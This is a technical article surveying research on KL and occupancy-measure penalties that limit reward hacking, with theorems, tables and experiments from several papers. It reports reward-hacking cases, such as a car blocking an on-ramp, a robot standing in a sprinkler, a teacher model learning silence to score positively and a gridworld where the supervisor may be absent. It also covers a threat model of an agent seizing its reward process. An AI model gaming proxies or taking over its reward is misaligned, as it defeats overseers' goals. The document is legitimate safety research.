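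In longer tasks, a small change in actions has more time to affect outcomes. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) construct a case where an agent almost always starts in a good state and at each step may slip into a bad one, where it stays. With a discount factor of 0.99, a base policy that has a 1% chance of slipping at each step spends half of its discounted time in the bad state. A policy with a 2% chance spends two-thirds of its discounted time there, although its action probabilities differ from the base policy's by an average of only 0.0013 nats per step.

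If the discount factor is 0.999 and the policies slip 0.1% and 0.2% of the time, they spend almost the same shares of time in the bad state as before, but the average divergence is ten times smaller. The total divergence over the episode is about 0.13 nats in both cases, so a limit on the total would still restrict the change.

Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulator of diabetes patients. One policy's insulin doses were close to the base policy's but usually slightly lower, and over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

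### When the choice matters

For a chatbot that writes a single answer, the two ways of measuring KL agree. If the whole answer counts as one action, the answer is also the outcome. If each token counts as an action, the state is the text so far. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so the probability of reaching that text is the product of its token probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in this case the KL divergence between occupancy measures equals the sum of the divergences at each token, with later tokens discounted.

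An agent that uses tools also changes things outside its text. Many sequences of commands can leave a database in the same state, and one wrong command can damage it for the rest of the task. Laidlaw and colleagues expect distance in actions and distance in outcomes to diverge as developers train language models over long conversations and with tools, but they did not test such an agent.

Developers of these agents would also have to decide what counts as a state. If the state is the full transcript, including everything the tools returned, only one sequence of actions can lead to it. The environment's probabilities cancel in the density ratio, so the occupancy KL again equals the discounted sum of the action divergences, and harmless rewording is penalised as much as before. To get a different measure, the developers must define the state as the condition of the world, such as the contents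 of the files. They must also leave the actions out if they want typing and clicking to count as the same. The description of the state then becomes part of the regulariser, which won't penalise deleting the backup if the description omits it.

### Hacking as doing worse than the base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues start from the idea that people choose a proxy because it works for the behaviour they have in mind. They require the proxy and the true reward to be positively correlated over the states and actions that the base policy visits:

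$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_0}\!\left[\frac{r_{\text{proxy}}-J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}\cdot\frac{r_{\text{true}}-J_{\text{true}}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\right]=\rho>0$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the base policy's occupancy measure, scaled to sum to one. $J(\pi)$ is a policy's average reward under its own scaled occupancy measure, $\sigma_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under $\mu_0$, and $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation coefficient.

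One example is a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The true reward is higher when commutes are shorter, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving the two are correlated. But a policy trained only to raise average speed stops a car on the on-ramp, so traffic on the highway flows freely while the cars behind that car wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation in ordinary driving isn't evidence that the two are still correlated when a car blocks the on-ramp.

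Laidlaw and colleagues say that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for a correlated proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This threshold makes practical sense, because the developers could have used the base policy instead. It is also lenient, because if the true reward rises from 5 to 10 during training and then falls to 6, the final policy isn't hacking by this definition, even though stopping earlier would have been much better.

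A learned reward can meet the correlation condition fairly easily. If a reward model's mean squared error under the base policy is 10% of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 0.9. The model can still be wrong by any amount in states the base policy never reaches.

### The improvement theorem

Theorem 5.1 in *Correlated Proxies* gives a lower bound on the change in true reward. It applies to any policy that never visits a state or takes an action that the base policy never does:

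$$\frac{J_{\text{true}}(\pi)-J_{\text{true}}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\ge\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)-J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_0)}\right)$$

The left-hand side is the rise in true reward, and the first term in the brackets is the rise in proxy reward, both in standard deviations. The second term contains the chi-squared divergence between $\mu_\pi$, the occupancy measure of the trained policy, and the occupancy measure of the base policy.

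Suppose that in ordinary driving the standard deviation is 5 km/h for average speed and 4 minutes for commute time, and that the correlation between speed and short commutes is 0.8. A trained policy raises average speed by 4.5 km/h, with a chi-squared divergence of 1. The proxy has risen by 0.9 standard deviations and the penalty is 0.6, so the true reward has risen by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations, which means commutes are at least 1.5 minutes shorter. If speed had risen by only 2.5 km/h at the same divergence, the bound would be −0.125, and commutes could be up to half a minute longer.

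The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz argument from the last section. We rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, then subtract $\rho$ times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has variance $1-\rho^2$, so changing the policy can raise its mean by at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$. Any further rise in the proxy must come from a rise in the true reward.

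The proxy reward can rise by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations. To guarantee any improvement in true reward, a policy must achieve more than a fraction $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ of that maximum, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. That fraction is 60% at a correlation of 0.8 and 95% at 0.3. With a chi-squared divergence of 1, even a policy that achieves the maximum is guaranteed a gain in true reward of at most 0.5 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.8, and 0.15 at 0.3.

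Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive the worst case over all true rewards with a given correlation. If $g$ is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the true gain is at least

$$\rho g-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

In the traffic example, the sharper bound guarantees that commutes are 1.8 minutes shorter instead of 1.5. But both bounds are positive under the same condition, $g>\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$, so the sharper one doesn't guarantee an improvement in any case where the other doesn't.

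To make the bound as high as possible, Laidlaw and colleagues train the policy to maximise

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_0)},\qquad \lambda=\sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

The base policy has a bound of zero, so the policy with the highest bound can't earn less true reward than the base policy, but it might not earn more. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct two tasks. In one, some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a bound above zero. In the other, the policy with the highest bound is also the best under the true reward.

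The square root is essential because, close to the base policy, the proxy gain grows in proportion to the size of a change, while the chi-squared divergence grows with its square. Without the root, a small enough change that raises the proxy would always raise it by more than the penalty, even if the change lowered the true reward. An ordinary KL penalty has the same weakness.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalties on the average divergence between action probabilities can't provide this guarantee. They take the example of the agent that slips into a bad state and choose a proxy that prefers that state. They then add two states where the proxy and the true reward agree, which keeps the overall correlation positive. For any f-divergence with a continuous $f$, and any increasing function of it, if the task is long enough, the penalty is smaller than the proxy reward the agent gains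 by slipping.

### Estimating the distance between outcomes

A developer can read action probabilities directly from a model, but in a complicated environment nobody can write down the occupancy measure. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio of the two occupancy measures with a second network, called a discriminator. They collect experience from both policies and train the discriminator to tell which policy each state and action came from. Its output $d(s,a)$ minimises

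$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\big[\log(1+e^{-d(s,a)})\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\mu_0}\big[\log(1+e^{d(s,a)})\big]$$

If a state and action appear 30 times in the trained policy's data and 10 times in an equal amount of the base policy's data, the best output is log 3, or about 1.10. In general, it is the logarithm of the occupancy ratio. The average of $e^d-1$ over the trained policy's experience then estimates the chi-squared divergence. PPO updates the policy with the adjusted reward

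$$r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\widehat{\chi^2}}}\,e^{d(s,a)}$$

and training alternates between the discriminator and the policy. Laidlaw and colleagues call the method occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO).

The exponential makes the chi-squared penalty unstable. Training crashed unless the penalty term was clipped, and the divergence estimate left out the most extreme 1% of values at each end. Clipping weakens the penalty on large ratios, and chi-squared was chosen because it penalises those ratios heavily. However, making the clipping limit ten times larger or smaller changed the results little.

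A poorly trained discriminator is a bigger problem. Liu and colleagues found that the original method gave the discriminator too few updates, so the policy still visited states that the base policy rarely or never reached. More updates greatly reduced those visits.

### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments. Besides traffic, these were:

- A pandemic simulator, where the policy sets lockdown levels and the proxy omits their political cost.
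- A glucose simulator, where the true reward measures the patient's health and the proxy emphasises the cost of insulin.
- A chatbot (RLHF), where a reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.
- A gridworld, where a robot waters tomatoes but can stand in a sprinkler from which every tomato appears watered.

They trained five runs at each of several penalty strengths. The table shows each method's median true reward at its best strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

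| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, state occupancy | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | same as actions | 7.07 |
| Chi-squared, state occupancy | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | same as actions | 9.07 |
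| KL, state-action occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the learned policy performed far worse than the base policy in every environment. In the four environments where the choice between actions and occupancy matters, penalties on state-action occupancy gave better results than penalties on actions, with either divergence. The difference was clearest in the glucose environment. No action penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues tried beat the base policy there, while the chi-squared penalty on state-action occupancy closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. In the traffic environment, the action penalties already worked well. In the pandemic simulator,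 the best method closed only 21% of the gap.

Penalties on states alone were less consistent. They did best in the pandemic simulator, but in traffic the chi-squared version barely improved on the base policy. The KL version had a good median in traffic, but its results varied so widely between runs that at least one run must have performed very badly.

The comparison between KL and chi-squared is also less clear. For the chatbot, chi-squared had a slightly higher median win rate, and its main advantage was that its results varied less between runs. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' answers with the base model's, the five chi-squared runs won between 52.0% and 54.0% of the time. The KL runs had a median of 51.5%, but one won only 11.9% of the time.

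Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty strength using the true reward, which a developer usually can't do. The choice mattered a lot. For glucose, the chi-squared penalty on state-action occupancy beat the base policy at three of the seven strengths they tried, from 0.005 to 0.025. At the strongest setting, 0.05, it scored −113.3, well below the base policy's −72.6. That setting equals the proxy's standard deviation, which is high enough for any positive correlation, so a policy that exactly optimised the objective should have done at least as well as the base policy. The shortfall probably comes from errors in estimating the divergence and training the policy, which the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover.

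### When no penalty strength works

In June 2026, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, asked whether an occupancy penalty could select the desired policy even with a perfectly chosen strength. They used four gridworlds:

- In Box Moving, the agent should push a box upwards, but it can collect a spurious bonus by repeatedly pressing a cell that tends to move the box down.
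- In Absent Supervisor, the shortest route crosses a forbidden cell, and the agent pays a penalty only if a supervisor is present.
- In Tomato Watering, a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato.
- In Rocks and Diamonds, diamonds are worth 1 and rocks −1, but a switch makes the observed reward for rocks 10.

In each gridworld, they trained a safe starting policy in a version without the opportunity to hack, a hacking policy on the observed reward, and a desired policy on the true reward. They then checked whether any strength $\lambda$ gives the desired policy a higher penalised score than both of the others. Let $J$ be a policy's observed reward and $D$ its distance from the starting policy. If the hacking policy is farther away than the desired one, $\lambda$ must satisfy

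$$\frac{J_{\text{hack}}-J_{\text{desired}}}{D_{\text{hack}}-D_{\text{desired}}}<\lambda<\frac{J_{\text{desired}}-J_{\text{start}}}{D_{\text{desired}}}$$

Suppose the starting policy has an observed reward of 2, the desired policy has 5 at a distance of 1.5, and the hacking policy has 20 at a distance of 3. After the penalty, the desired policy scores higher than the hacking policy only if the penalty strength is above 10, and higher than the starting policy only if it is below 2. No strength meets both conditions. If the hacking policy were at a distance of 10, any strength between 1.76 and 2 would meet both. When the hacking policy has the higher observed reward, a suitable strength exists only if the desired policy gains more observed reward per unit of distance from the starting policy than the hacking policy does.

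Opryshko and colleagues ran this test on ten training seeds with two kinds of policy. A soft-Q policy is more likely to choose actions with higher estimated future reward. An epsilon-greedy policy takes the action with the highest estimate but acts at random 5% of the time. The table shows the percentage of seeds for which at least one strength worked.

| Policy and distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
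|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-Q, root of chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft-Q, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Epsilon-greedy, root of chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Epsilon-greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

These figures are generous, because the suitable strength could differ from seed to seed and a developer would have to find it without seeing the true reward.

Their own method, modification-considering value learning, filters the agent's experience instead of penalising distance. When a reward differs from what the agent's reward model predicts, the algorithm trains one copy of the agent with the new experience and one without it. It keeps the experience only if the copy trained with it scores at least as well under the agent's current estimates. The method performed about as well as training on the true reward in all four gridworlds and in three simulated control tasks.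 However, it needs initial data free of hacking, and in Tomato Watering it also needed a model of the world that tracked which tomatoes were really watered. Without the filter, training on a reward model that was fitted to the clean data and then frozen worked as well as training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, so much of the benefit may come from having clean data.

The gridworld results are compatible with Theorem 5.1. Suppose the proxy is positively correlated with the true reward under the starting policy, and the hacking policy earns less true reward than the starting policy. If the penalty uses the root of chi-squared as the distance and has the strength the theorem prescribes, the hacking policy can't have a higher penalised score than the starting policy, because the theorem would imply that it earned more true reward. But the starting policy can still outscore the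 desired one, in which case training would avoid the hack but miss the improvement. A developer who weakens the penalty to reach the desired policy loses the guarantee, and the hacking policy may outscore the starting policy before the desired policy does.

The test is also stricter than a developer needs, since it considers only three policies. Training with a penalty could find a fourth that achieves part of the improvement without hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues raised the true reward from 5.86 to 9.17 in their tomato-watering gridworld, whereas Opryshko and colleagues found a suitable penalty strength for Tomato Watering in at most 30% of seeds. The two groups started from different base policies. Laidlaw and colleagues trained theirs on the true reward and then made it act at random 10% of the time, so a much better policy was probably close by.

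## Choosing the base policy

The guarantees so far limit how much worse the trained policy can be than the base policy, so they are useful only if the base policy behaves acceptably. Designers usually trust people, such as the contractors who write example answers, but the base policy is only a model of those people. Cohen and colleagues show that a policy can stay close to this model and still do things the people would never do.

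### The people and the model of them

Suppose an administrator never deletes her company's backup, but a model that learned from her records deletes it 1% of the time. The model is a good imitation by the usual measure, because the administrator's KL divergence from it is only 0.01 nats. If the model is then used as the base policy and reinforcement learning leaves it unchanged, the trained policy's divergence from the base policy is zero, but its divergence from the administrator is infinite because she never deletes the backup.

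KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule for ordinary distances that two houses each within a mile of the same shop are within two miles of each other. Cohen and colleagues prove that the trained policy and the trusted policy can both be arbitrarily close to the base policy while the trained policy's divergence from the trusted one is infinite.

The problem arises because training a model to predict people's actions lowers KL(trusted‖base), which averages over the actions people take. Giving a little probability to an action they never take affects this divergence only by leaving slightly less for the actions they do take. The designer wants to limit KL(trained‖trusted), which averages over the trained policy's actions and is infinite if that policy ever takes an action people never take.

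### How an ideal imitator leaves an opening

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows that this gap remains even for an ideal imitator. The imitator assigns a weight to every program that could have produced the people's actions. A program n bits long starts with a weight proportional to $2^{-n}$, so simpler explanations count for more, and Bayes' rule updates the weights as data arrive. The imitator predicts the next action using the weighted average of the programs' predictions. This procedure is called Solomonoff induction. No computer can run it exactly, but it is a standard idealisation of careful, open-minded prediction.

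Suppose there are only two of these programs. One always keeps the backup. The other keeps it until the disk first fills up, then deletes it at every opportunity. The second program is 10 bits longer, so it starts with 1/1,024 of the first one's weight. If the disk never filled up while the administrator was at work, both programs fit 10,000 days of records equally well, and the ratio of their weights stays the same. When the disk does fill up, the imitator gives deletion a probability of about 0.1%.

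A trained policy that always deletes from that point on incurs a KL penalty of 6.9 nats for the first deletion. That deletion rules out the first program, so the imitator then predicts more deletions, and the trained policy can keep deleting with no further penalty. If the imitator had instead treated each deletion as an independent event with a probability of one in a thousand, the penalty for a hundred deletions would have been about 690 nats.

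The general proof follows the same steps:

1. Pick an event that has never happened, and a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward once it does. A program can find such a policy by searching.
2. For every program in the imitator's mixture, construct a variant that behaves identically until the event and then switches to the high-reward policy.
3. The variant is at most Δ bits longer than the original, so its starting weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's.
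4. The original and the variant make the same predictions until the event, so no amount of earlier data changes the ratio of their weights.
5. When the event occurs, the variants together hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight, and all of them predict the high-reward policy.

The imitator therefore gives any later sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the high-reward policy $\pi$ gives it. The density ratio is never above $2^\Delta$, and if $\xi$ is the imitator,

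$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\le\Delta\log 2,\qquad \Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi_{\text{past}})+d$$

$K(x)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces $x$. $U$ is the quantity that the policy maximises, such as the sum of its rewards, and $E$ is the event. The third term is for the number that determines when the search stops, which is the target reward $v$ times the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. Since $v$ can be any value below the maximum, one can choose it to make this number simple, but this gives up some reward. The constant $d$ covers the code for the search. Each bit adds 0.69 nats to the bound. Cohen and colleagues divide by log 2 where the proof allows multiplying, which gives a looser bound in nats.

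The bound doesn't depend on how the trusted people behave or on how long the policy acts after the event. KL divergence adds up over time, but an agent adds none while it copies the base policy, so it still has its whole KL budget when something new happens.

The theorem matters for safety only if achieving near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could maximise its reward permanently by taking control of the process that sets it. They assume that the agent is clever enough to find such a strategy and that no safe strategy earns as much reward.

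The size of Δ also matters. If the search code and the other terms came to 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats, far above the 10 or 20 nats that a developer might allow for one conversation. Over an agent's lifetime of ten million tokens, though, that is only 0.00007 nats per token. The theorem is therefore a stronger warning about long-running agents than about chatbots that write single replies.

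### Why more data helps so slowly

With more demonstrations, fewer events are unprecedented, so the simplest unprecedented event becomes more complex and the bound rises. Cohen and colleagues prove that it rises extremely slowly, because the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly over time than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The proof uses the event "the time is now step T", which is always unprecedented when it happens. Some enormous numbers, such as ten to the power of a billion, have very short descriptions, so there is always a future step that is simple to describe. That step could be too remote to matter, but there are also simple steps nearby, because an agent's age always reaches a power of two before it doubles. Ignoring small overheads, describing which power takes about 4.3 bits when the agent is a million steps old and 5.3 bits at a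 trillion steps. A million times more data therefore adds one bit, or 0.69 nats, to this part of the bound.

Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets. They conclude that developers shouldn't aim for ideal Bayesian imitation when building a base policy for a goal-directed agent.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

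To see whether real models have a similar weakness, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation. The open model Mixtral-8x7B, without any fine-tuning, played the student and served as the base policy. After each student reply, the teacher's reward was a small classifier's score, from 0 to 1, of how positive the reply sounded. Conversations ended after 256 tokens.

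The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token but couldn't find a strength that worked. At lower strengths, the penalty stopped constraining the agent once it found a high-reward strategy, and at higher ones the agent learned nothing. They then built a policy network with a hard limit on the KL divergence over the whole conversation. At each token, the network chose how much of the remaining divergence to use. They raised the limit gradually during training, from zero to 10 nats in four runs and to 20 nats in three. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

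When allowed a KL divergence of 20 nats from the base policy, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing back. An empty reply counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5. It also uses very few tokens, so a silent conversation fits in many more rewards. The teacher switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. With only 10 nats, it could not change the spacing or guarantee silence, but it still used most of the allowed divergence to move the conversation towards silence.

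GPT-3.5-turbo then compared transcripts. It rated the 10-nat teacher better than the base model in 15.3% of comparisons and the 20-nat teacher better in 11.3%. It rated the 20-nat teacher more complex or unpredictable than the base model in only 4.0% of comparisons.

Cohen and colleagues argue that the trained teacher, which was 10 nats from Mixtral, was even further from the people whose writing Mixtral imitates. If a policy always does something that people do one time in 22,000, its divergence from them is 10 nats. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you."

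That inference is plausible, but it depends on a guess about the training data, which nobody measured. A limit of 10 nats would also be loose even if the base policy were perfect. As an earlier section showed, it would allow a policy to give a one-in-a-million answer three times out of four. The experiment clearly shows that a policy can adopt a simple, bad behaviour while staying within a KL budget, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from imperfect imitation.

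The experiment also doesn't test whether the most rewarding behaviour will be simple. The theorem relies on near-optimal policies being simple because a short program can find them by searching for high reward, whereas silence is simple whatever the reward is. The experiment does support the claim that an optimiser can redirect an imitator towards simple behaviour with only a small KL penalty.

### Budgets per token and per conversation

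Most of the silent teacher's KL divergence came from the first few turns. After several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicted more empty turns, so staying silent added almost no further divergence. A per-token average hides this kind of switch because the average shrinks as the conversation gets longer.

Cohen and colleagues tested this by training the agents further on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average KL per token. If the average measured how different the behaviour was, the longer conversations should have looked more normal. With a total budget of 10 nats, empty turns were about as frequent as before, and with 20 nats they were more frequent.

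A developer who tunes a fixed penalty strength, beta, on short conversations may also find that the policy behaves differently in long ones. Suppose switching to a new behaviour adds 10 nats of KL divergence once, beta is 0.1, and the new behaviour earns an extra 0.01 of proxy reward per token. The penalty is 1 in total, so the extra reward exceeds it in any conversation with more than 100 tokens left.

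Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think in terms of total KL. This has a drawback for long tasks, because harmless changes add up too. At 0.05 nats per token, a policy moves 500 nats over a 10,000-token task, 50 times as far as over a 200-token answer. A total limit that suits the short answer would leave little room for improvement in the long task. Recording when the KL accumulates, as well as the total, would help developers spot a switch in behaviour, which appears as a burst of KL followed by almost none.

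### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different base policy, which uses only the most credible of the Bayesian imitator's weighted programs. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these programs assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person what to do.

To choose the credible programs, rank them by weight and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight down to and including it. Suppose there are three programs:

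| Program | Weight | Keeps the backup | Deletes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 100% | 0% |
| B | 0.09 | 50% | 50% |
| C | 0.01 | 0% | 100% |

The ordinary Bayesian imitator deletes the backup 5.5% of the time. With α = 0.05, the pessimistic imitator uses A and B but not C. It keeps the backup with probability 0.5 and otherwise asks for help, so it never deletes it.

This tightens the constraint for a simple reason. If the program that truly describes the trusted people is among the credible ones, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do. The trained policy's density ratio to the imitator is then at least as large as its ratio to the people, so

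$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{pessimistic imitator})\ge\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{trusted people})$$

Any policy within 5 nats of the imitator is also within 5 nats of the people it imitates. If those people would never delete the backup, no policy with finite divergence from the imitator would delete it either.

The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ if α is below δ times the starting weight of the true program. That weight could be tiny. For a 100-bit program and δ = 1%, α would have to be below about $8\times10^{-33}$, so the imitator would consider a vast number of rival programs at first. The more of them there are, the more often they disagree and the more often the imitator asks for help. Even the harmless choice can add a lot of KL divergence. In the example above, always keeping the backup adds 0.69 nats per decision. Sometimes every action would exceed the KL limit,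 and the trained policy then has to ask for help as well.

The requests become rarer over time. In earlier work, Cohen and colleagues proved that the cubes of the probabilities of asking at each step have a finite sum over all time. The decline can still be quite slow, for example from about 10% after a thousand steps to 1% after a million.

Nobody can yet build this imitator, because it would have to weigh every possible program. A rough substitute would be to train several neural networks and take the lowest probability any of them gives. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the important explanations of the data. Networks trained on the same text could easily make the same mistake.

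### Pretrained and fine-tuned models

Developers of chat assistants mostly choose a base policy from models they already have. A pretrained model imitates everyone who wrote its training text, including people no designer would trust. A supervised fine-tuned model is closer to trusted behaviour because it imitates chosen examples, but its fine-tuning data is far smaller than the pretraining text.

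The fine-tuned model also allows a much tighter KL limit. Suppose the pretrained model follows instructions 20% of the time, the fine-tuned model does so 95% of the time, and the goal is 99%. Reaching the goal requires a KL divergence of at least 1.54 nats from the pretrained model, but only 0.025 nats from the fine-tuned one. If both models produce some harmful behaviour once in a thousand replies, a limit of 1.54 nats would allow the trained policy to produce it up to 31% of the time, whereas a limit of 0.025 nats would allow only 1.4%. A pretrained base needs the looser limit to allow for changes that fine-tuning could have made beforehand, but reinforcement learning can use that allowance to make other changes instead.

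Direct preference optimisation (DPO) usually uses the fine-tuned model as its base policy. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that this can limit performance, because the method penalises departures from the model it is supposed to improve. The paper's experiments with the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral used AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which another language model judges the answers. According to the summary in *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), weakening the KL constraint raised the score from 12.36 to 16.25, but weakening it further lowered the score. Replacing the base policy with a stronger model already trained on preferences raised the score to 20.25. Llama 3, from a different model family, gave poorer results as a base.

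Compatibility probably matters because KL counts every difference in wording, so the trained policy is penalised for its style when the base policy prefers other phrases, even if the content is the same. The higher scores don't show that a stronger base is also safer. A model that has already been through preference training may have learned to exploit judges' preferences, and a penalty measured from that model would preserve that behaviour.

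### Expert demonstrations

In robotics, the base policy often comes from a few recordings of an expert. Cohen and colleagues' ideal imitator leaves too many possibilities open in new situations, but neural networks trained on small sets of demonstrations can be too certain in them. Rudner, Lu and colleagues found in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) that such networks became more certain in situations the expert had never visited, even though their predictions there were poor.

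These networks output a Gaussian distribution over a continuous action, such as the force on a joint, with a mean $\mu_0$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_0$. If the trained policy is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}-\frac12$$

Suppose the mean actions of the trained policy and the base policy differ by 0.1, and the trained policy has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the base policy has the same standard deviation, the KL divergence is 0.5 nats. If the base policy's standard deviation is ten times smaller, the divergence is 97 nats, and the penalty pulls the trained policy's mean towards the base policy's 100 times as strongly. The penalty then forces the trained policy to copy the base policy's bad guesses in states the expert's demonstrations don't cover.

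To isolate the effect of variance, Rudner and colleagues kept the base policy's mean actions fixed and changed only its variance. As the variance shrank, the KL penalty and the gradients exploded, and the trained policy's returns fell or collapsed. The usual remedies didn't solve the problem. Networks still became overconfident even when rewarded for randomness during training, and averaging several networks helped only partly. Setting a minimum variance kept the KL divergence finite but didn't identify where the base policy should stop constraining the trained one.

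A Gaussian process did work as a base policy. It compares each new situation with the demonstrations and becomes less certain as the similarity decreases. In a task where a simulated hand opens a door, Rudner and colleagues gave every base policy the same mean actions, which succeeded about 80% of the time on their own. With the Gaussian process's variances, the trained policy succeeded nearly every time. With variances from neural networks, including groups of networks, it succeeded at most 20% of the time and later got worse. The Gaussian process slowed training, increasing the time per pass from 12 to 47 seconds in a running task with 15,000 data points.

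A Gaussian process base policy suits learning better than it suits safety. Far from the demonstrations, it spreads its probability widely, so the trained policy can explore there with little KL penalty. In those same situations, Cohen and colleagues want a base policy that forbids anything the expert might not do. No single base policy can provide both, so a designer has to decide whether the trained policy should experiment in unfamiliar situations or stop and ask. Rudner and colleagues' formula doesn't apply directly to language models, which don't output Gaussian actions, but it would still be worth checking how confident a chat model is on prompts unlike its fine-tuning examples before using it as a base.

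### A base policy with less information

Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL*, train the base policy alongside the agent but give it only part of the agent's information. For instance, the agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot may receive the state of the robot's joints and the location of a target, while the base policy, which they call the default policy, receives only the state of the joints. The base policy learns to predict what the agent does on average, such as walking forwards, and the KL penalty discourages the agent from departing from that behaviour unless doing so earns enough extra reward.

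Suppose the agent turns left at a junction for half of its targets and right for the other half. The default policy can't see the target, so it gives each turn a probability of one half, and the agent's penalty at the junction is 0.69 nats. In a corridor, where the agent always walks forwards, the penalty is zero. The agent is in effect penalised for using the hidden information. Galashov and colleagues prove that the average penalty is at least the mutual information between the hidden part of the situation and the action, which measures how much can be learned about one from the other. In their experiments, the penalty rose sharply when the robot reached a target and had to turn, and was much lower in between.

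The method made learning much faster in tasks with rare rewards and complicated bodies. It helped little or not at all when rewards were frequent or the body was simple. It also worked better than a penalty measured from an old copy of the agent. In a set of 30 navigation and game tasks with 648 possible actions, even a default policy that received no input was useful. It learned that the agent moves forwards about 70% of the time and backwards about 10%, which is a better starting point for exploration than giving every action the same probability. The benefit disappeared when the researchers used a smaller, hand-picked set of actions.

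The default policy is still not a safe base, because it learns from the agent. If the agent discovers a hack that works for every target, the hack becomes part of the default and the penalty for it disappears. A designer could instead train the restricted policy on trusted behaviour and then freeze it. The penalty would then favour trusted habits that don't depend on the particular task. Galashov and colleagues reused frozen default policies from one task to speed up learning on another, but they didn't test them against a faulty reward.

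### Resetting the base during training

A fixed base policy becomes less suitable as the trained policy improves, since the penalty grows even if every change is good. Some developers therefore replace the base policy with the current policy at regular intervals. In theory this is the same as weakening the penalty. In the summarising example, four updates at beta = 2 that each took the latest policy as the base led to the optimum for beta = 0.5. In general, k rounds lead to

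$$\pi_k(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}$$

which is the optimum for a single run with a penalty strength of beta/k. The equivalence assumes that every round reaches its own optimum. It says nothing about which policies training passes through on the way, or about where it ends up if it stops short.

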